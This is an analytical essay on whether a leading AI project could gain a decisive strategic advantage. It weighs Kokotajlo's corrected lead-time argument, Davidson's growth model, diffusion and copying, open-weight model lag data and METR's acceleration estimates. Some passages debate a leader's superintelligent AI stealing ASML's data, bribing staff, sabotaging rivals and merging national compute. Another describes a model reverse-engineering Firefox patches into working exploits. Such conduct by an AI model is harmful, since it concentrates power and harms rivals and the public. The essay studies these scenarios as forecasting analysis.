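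Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that many recent gains in model capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that computing power is still an important foundation for AI research, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that monitoring large computer clusters would therefore do less to slow the spread of dangerous AI. Another reader replied that the strongest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

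Computing power still matters when the gains come from algorithms, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI multiplies a company's research labour by ten but its computing power stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5 times. A tenfold speedup also requires ten times the computing power. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, because a company has good reason to buy more computing power when its researchers become more productive.

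Some ideas also work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. He thinks this is only a small obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. It is a larger obstacle to a poorly funded project with brilliant secrets, which might be unable to test or benefit from them.

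Christiano seems to have underestimated how much algorithms would contribute. But his objection to hoarding depends only on the weaker claim that a project must keep buying expensive inputs, and that claim has held up well. Dai's compromise lets a company pay for those inputs while keeping many of its ideas to itself.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in clock time

In January 2021, Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* reported a different problem in his argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. He noticed the mistake a few months after writing the original essay, and as far as he could tell, none of the commenters who had attacked his claim that a leader could keep its lead had noticed it. A project's lead in ideas is how many more innovations it can use than its rival. Its lead in clock time is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's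 current position. The toy model showed that a lead in ideas can grow, but the thirty-year threshold is a lead in clock time.

Suppose that every project hoards everything and makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the ideas it already has. The leader has *A*(*t*) = *A*₀*e*^(*kt*) ideas at time *t*, and its rival follows the same curve *L* years behind. The gap between them is

*A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − *L*) = *A*(*t*)(1 − *e*^(−*kL*)),

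which grows as fast as *A*(*t*) itself. The lead in clock time stays at *L*. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart when they get there.

His conclusion still holds in this case because the project needs a shorter lead. At the ordinary pace it would need to be thirty years ahead, so a three-year lead is too short. At ten times that pace it needs only three years, and it is still three years ahead.

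But projects don't hoard all their ideas. Kokotajlo next supposed that the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. A project's private share is the fraction of its new ideas that it discovers itself and hoards. In the car analogy, a strong wind now provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration and pushes the other car just as hard.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 10 are private, and the rival gains only the 90 public ones. A three-year lead is then 270 ideas, since the rival needs three years to gain that many. Now everything speeds up tenfold. The rival gains 900 ideas a year and covers the same 270 in 0.3 years, so the leader has lost nine-tenths of its lead in clock time without losing a single secret. A three-year lead would now take 2,700 ideas, and the leader's private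 discoveries widen the gap by only 100 ideas a year. Restoring the old lead takes

(2,700 − 270) / 100 ≈ 24 years.

The leader can stay as close to dominance as before even if its lead shrinks. Before the speed-up it had a tenth of the lead it needed (3 years out of 30), and a lead of 0.3 years is still a tenth of the 3 years it needs afterwards. The speed-up alone brings the leader no closer to the threshold if the private share is 10%, but takes it all the way there if everyone hoards. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

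The result depends heavily on the private share. If the leader starts three years ahead, needs the equivalent of thirty, and has a rival with no secrets, the same arithmetic gives:

| Leader's private share | Progress needed, in years at the ordinary pace | Time at 10 times the pace | Time at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 243 | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 63 | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |
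| 50% | 27 | 2.7 years | 3.2 months |

A faster takeoff gets the leader to the threshold sooner, but the world makes the same amount of progress on the way. If the whole takeoff contains a century's worth of progress, a leader reaches the threshold in time with a private share of 30% but not with 10%.

Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Given the table, that looks reasonable, but only if the company hoards its work and its rivals hoard very little. If the leader keeps 30 new ideas a year to itself, the rival keeps 20 of its own, and both use 70 public ones, the gap grows by 10 ideas a year and the progress needed goes back up to 243 years.

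### What he kept

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. He had earlier asked for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead, and people suggested Google's search engine and the personal computers that Xerox's research centre built in the 1970s. Someone also warned that it is often hard to tell a project that is far ahead from one that is "off on a weird tangent". A three-year lead may just mean that well-funded competitors haven't yet decided to compete.

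He also listed things that might lengthen a lead. A leading company can lobby for regulations that hold back its competitors, and its reputation attracts talent and investment. More users may give it more data, which improves the product and brings in more users. He thought these effects would have to be very strong to make up for the clock time a lead automatically loses as the world speeds up.

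One reader asked whether the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas instead. Kokotajlo said "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky", and hoped somebody could find data on whether the lead needed had shortened as the world produced more ideas per year. In the illustration, the leader's lead is still too small when counted in ideas. It is 270 ideas, while the lead needed is 2,700, which is thirty years' worth at the old pace or three years' worth at the new one.

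Another reader suggested that each new capability brings a burst of easy discoveries and then slows down, so different projects would lead in different capabilities. One project might gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability without leading overall. Kokotajlo thought that if conquest requires many capabilities, the bursts might average out and leave the projects fairly even, but he wasn't sure.

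These exchanges took place while LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo had posted the essay, was choosing the best posts of 2019 for a book, and he recommended leaving his out. A reader objected that the flaw only changed the timing and that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said that his main argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to keep a lead. He said that if he corrected the essay, it would basically become the retraction. The reader thought the retraction was an even better contribution and still recommended the essay. The essay's title still holds, since it claims only that such an outcome is possible, but the argument no longer supports Kokotajlo's estimate of 30% or more unless the leader has a large private share.

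Nobody outside the leading AI companies can measure what share of their discoveries they keep private, partly because of redactions like Anthropic's, but the companies' secrecy suggests that the share is well above zero. If the top few companies keep most of their discoveries to themselves, they are closer to the two cars without the wind, and even a lead of several months could become decisive at a fast enough pace. Each secret that reaches a rival moves them back towards the case with the wind.

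## Do rivals copy faster when AI makes invention faster?

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to stay near today's pace no matter how fast research goes. His 2019 essay mentions two failed attempts to keep a technology secret, one by Britain and one by the United States. Rivals still needed years to catch up, and the reasons for those delays matter more for AI than how long they lasted.

Britain outlawed the recruitment of skilled workers for foreign industry in 1719, and from 1750 it banned the export of one kind of machinery after another. The historian David Jeremy, in *Damming the Flood* (1977), describes how poorly these laws worked. Parliament ended the controls on workers in 1824 and on machinery in 1843. The best-known person to take the technology abroad was Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, who sailed for America in 1789. The merchants who hired him in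 Rhode Island already had rough copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, but nobody could get them to work. Slater built working ones from memory by the end of 1790, 21 years after Arkwright's patent.

The Americans needed a person who knew how to build and run the machines. This fits Kokotajlo's view, since a project in which AIs do the research has no apprentices who might emigrate. Industry also spread slowly long after the bans ended. Mali's output per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*.

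The Soviet bomb is weaker support. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested one. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, after spending most of those four years finding uranium and building reactors and plants. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), reports estimates that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. The case is therefore good evidence that a leader can stay ahead of a rival that has stolen its design, but poor evidence that secrets leak slowly. If a rival's AI and robots could build reactors ten times faster, most of the four-year delay would disappear.

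### Davidson's growth model

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, published in August 2025, Davidson considered whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output. Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, although he notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. His equation for a country's output is

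*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. With *k* = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the larger economy begins by growing 2% a year and the smaller one 1%:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
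| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 48 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 |

In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so a real economy would have to run into physical limits before then.

The smaller economy reaches size 2 in year 50 and size 10 in year 90, each time fifty years after the larger one, so the lead in clock time never changes. The same is true in Kokotajlo's example of two cars on a motorway. Davidson avoids the mistake that Kokotajlo made in 2019. Davidson imagines a leader whose output is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If the leader is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

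Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it acted alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concluded that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thought AI might get the United States there, because Britain's output once grew about eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%. But Britain's gain took from 1500 to 1900 and only raised its share from 1% to 8%, so it is weak evidence that a country that is already large could pass one half. Davidson's other route, a bloc of the United States and its allies, is easier to believe because together they already produce more than half.

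Davidson found diffusion the strongest objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed. A leading country could try to prevent this, but its companies would be competing to sell to the whole world. Davidson also expected them to build abroad. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside the United States. He imagined American AIs teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots building the next generation there. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales. Davidson thought it might if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

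### Human engineers and artificial ones

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments and cited the section on leaks and spies from his 2019 essay. He argued that even if China made technological progress at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers who bought a new Chinese product would still need about as long as ever to take it apart, understand it and reproduce it. He also expected leaks to stop once AIs do all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could get a job among AIs in a data centre.

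Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing. A copier starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration. If AI can design a technology from nothing 100 times faster, it should be able to work from clues at least that much faster. He agreed that spying would decline but doubted that it mattered much. He thought that other companies had learned more about o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in 2024, from what OpenAI published and sold than from spying.

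Kokotajlo eventually noticed that Davidson had been assuming capable AI on both sides, while he himself had been assuming superintelligent AI on one side and human engineers on the other. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, diffusion might speed up almost 100-fold. Davidson accepted that a country with much worse AI might copy too slowly to catch up.

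That left the question of how much worse a project's AI is if it runs six months behind. Kokotajlo took his numbers from *AI 2027*, a scenario he and several colleagues had published that April. In it, when the leader's AI research runs at 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that such a gap might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. Kokotajlo added that even a rival who copied a product in a month or two would probably find it already obsolete. But these figures come from a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, and Kokotajlo called its account of industrial growth his "extremely unconfident best guess". If AI improves more slowly, a rival six months behind has engineers nearly as good as the leader's, and Davidson's argument about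 copying applies.

Davidson also pointed out that Germany might not need AI of its own. If several American companies sold access to equally good models, German firms could rent one and use it to copy American products. The seller might have good reason to allow this, unless it also made those products. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best AI for itself, sell the second best and refuse customers who might become competitors. That plan requires one company, or a government controlling several, to be far enough ahead that nobody else can make a better offer.

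### Factories, ASML and sabotage

Davidson expects AI progress to be fastest while it comes from better software, and then to slow as those gains run out. The laggard would soon have equally good AI, and could catch up if the build-up of robots and factories still had years to go. Kokotajlo expects the software phase to overlap with that build-up, so that the leader already owns more than half of the useful machinery by the time the laggard has comparable AI. He gave a 5% to 50% chance that superintelligent AIs could go from research to working nanotechnology in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%.

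Davidson had worked through a version for a single company. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so a company that acquired $1 trillion of it would need to double its holdings nine times to overtake everyone else. With a nine-month lead, it would have to double them every month. Davidson had originally expected a doubling to take about a year just after AI reaches human level, but after a reader questioned his starting point, he decided to start counting later, when AI is far better. He then suggested more realistic figures of a six-month lead, $250 billion and robots that double in a month. Six doublings turn $250 billion into $16 trillion, or 4% of the total. To reach $400 trillion within six months, the company's capital would have to double about every 17 days. Davidson thought that doubling might speed up along the way and that the rest of the world would not put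 all its capital into growth, but he said he would still bet against the company.

Kokotajlo went further, arguing that even Israel could outgrow the world if it had superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he conceded that if Israel had only 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would probably catch up quickly. So a small country would need to keep its lead in AI despite having far less computing power, and Kokotajlo called the whole scenario unlikely.

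They also disagreed about companies that the leader can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company, bribe its employees or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson answered that ASML keeps some of its data on offline computers and much of its knowledge in people's heads, and that going to its suppliers would take many months. That delay would use up most of a six-month lead.

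Davidson called sabotage of rivals by the leader Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If sabotage kept a runner-up from emerging, ASML would have none to wait for. Kokotajlo thought a company might also persuade its government to merge all the country's computing power into one project to beat China, with the merged project running mostly on that company's AI. Davidson objected that cyberattacks are illegal and might be detectable, that legislation is slow, and that governments dislike monopolies on critical technology. Both strategies go beyond inventing faster than others can copy, because the leader also prevents its rivals from inventing. We can't tell how well that would work from a thirty-year lead in technology.

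### Does the new version avoid the old mistake?

Kokotajlo cited his 2019 essay in this exchange without mentioning that he had withdrawn its main argument in 2021. He had not withdrawn the section on leaks, but even perfect security is not enough for a leader whose private share is small.

An automated leader might not depend on public research. Suppose a leader gains 100 ideas a year and is six months ahead of a rival with no secrets of its own, and then everything speeds up 100-fold. The threshold of thirty ordinary years becomes 0.3 years. If 10% of the leader's ideas are private, its lead drops to less than two days, and it must hoard ideas for more than two and a half years to reach the threshold. If 90% are private, the lead drops just as far at first, but the leader reaches the threshold in 12 days. If the rival has also automated its research and follows the same path without sharing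 anything, the lead stays at six months, equivalent to fifty ordinary years.

So the 2025 argument can still hold after the correction if AI research moves almost entirely inside the leading project. Kokotajlo gave a reason to expect this, since the leader's AIs would soon be doing far more research than everyone who publishes. However, he also expected the leader to sell its products worldwide. Whatever rivals can learn from those products counts as public in the model, even if the leader guards its data centre carefully.

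### How far behind are today's rivals?

Nobody can yet test how long people take to copy a superintelligence's inventions, but several groups have measured how long others take to match the best current models. They mostly compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

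The research group Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. It seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares closed models with the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The British government's AI Security Institute reports four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private tests, which developers can't train for.

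The last column below gives the pace, as a multiple of ordinary progress, at which each gap would be worth thirty years.

| Comparison | Gap | Pace needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days | 118 times |
| Best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 177 days | 62 times |
| Average, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 90 times |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | 51–60 times |
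| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4–7 months | 51–90 times |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | 36–45 times |

A decisive strategic advantage depends on the leader's gap over its nearest rival, which is probably another closed company and so may be much closer behind. But these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

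These lags don't show whether copying speeds up along with invention. In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap across all abilities at about three months in October 2025, slightly less than this year's. If copying had stayed at a fixed human speed, the lags would have held steady, and if it had kept up with invention, they would have shrunk as progress accelerated. The data are too noisy to distinguish these two possibilities, and the developers of open-weight models also do their own research.

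There is better evidence that AI helps people work from clues, as Davidson expected. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model worked back from the fix to the flaw and produced a working attack, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is months behind the best closed models in this field. A lagging AI can therefore already reverse-engineer some things faster than their makers can distribute them, though a software patch is much easier to copy than a robot factory.

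Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation requires no spy and runs at computer speed, so Claim 3 doesn't cover it. It also weakens Dai's case for selling access, because customers can learn much more from a model's answers than from a list of search results. The leader still has some protection, since rivals can distil only the models they can access, and the answers don't contain the methods that produced the model.

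Research at the leading companies has begun to speed up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

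At twice the earlier pace, a six-month lead contains one year of progress. To contain 30 years of progress, the same lead would require 60 times the earlier pace. METR also measured only AI research at one company. Kokotajlo's threshold concerns technology and industry as a whole, where there is no comparable speed-up. At 60 times its present growth rate, world output would double every five months instead of every 25 years.
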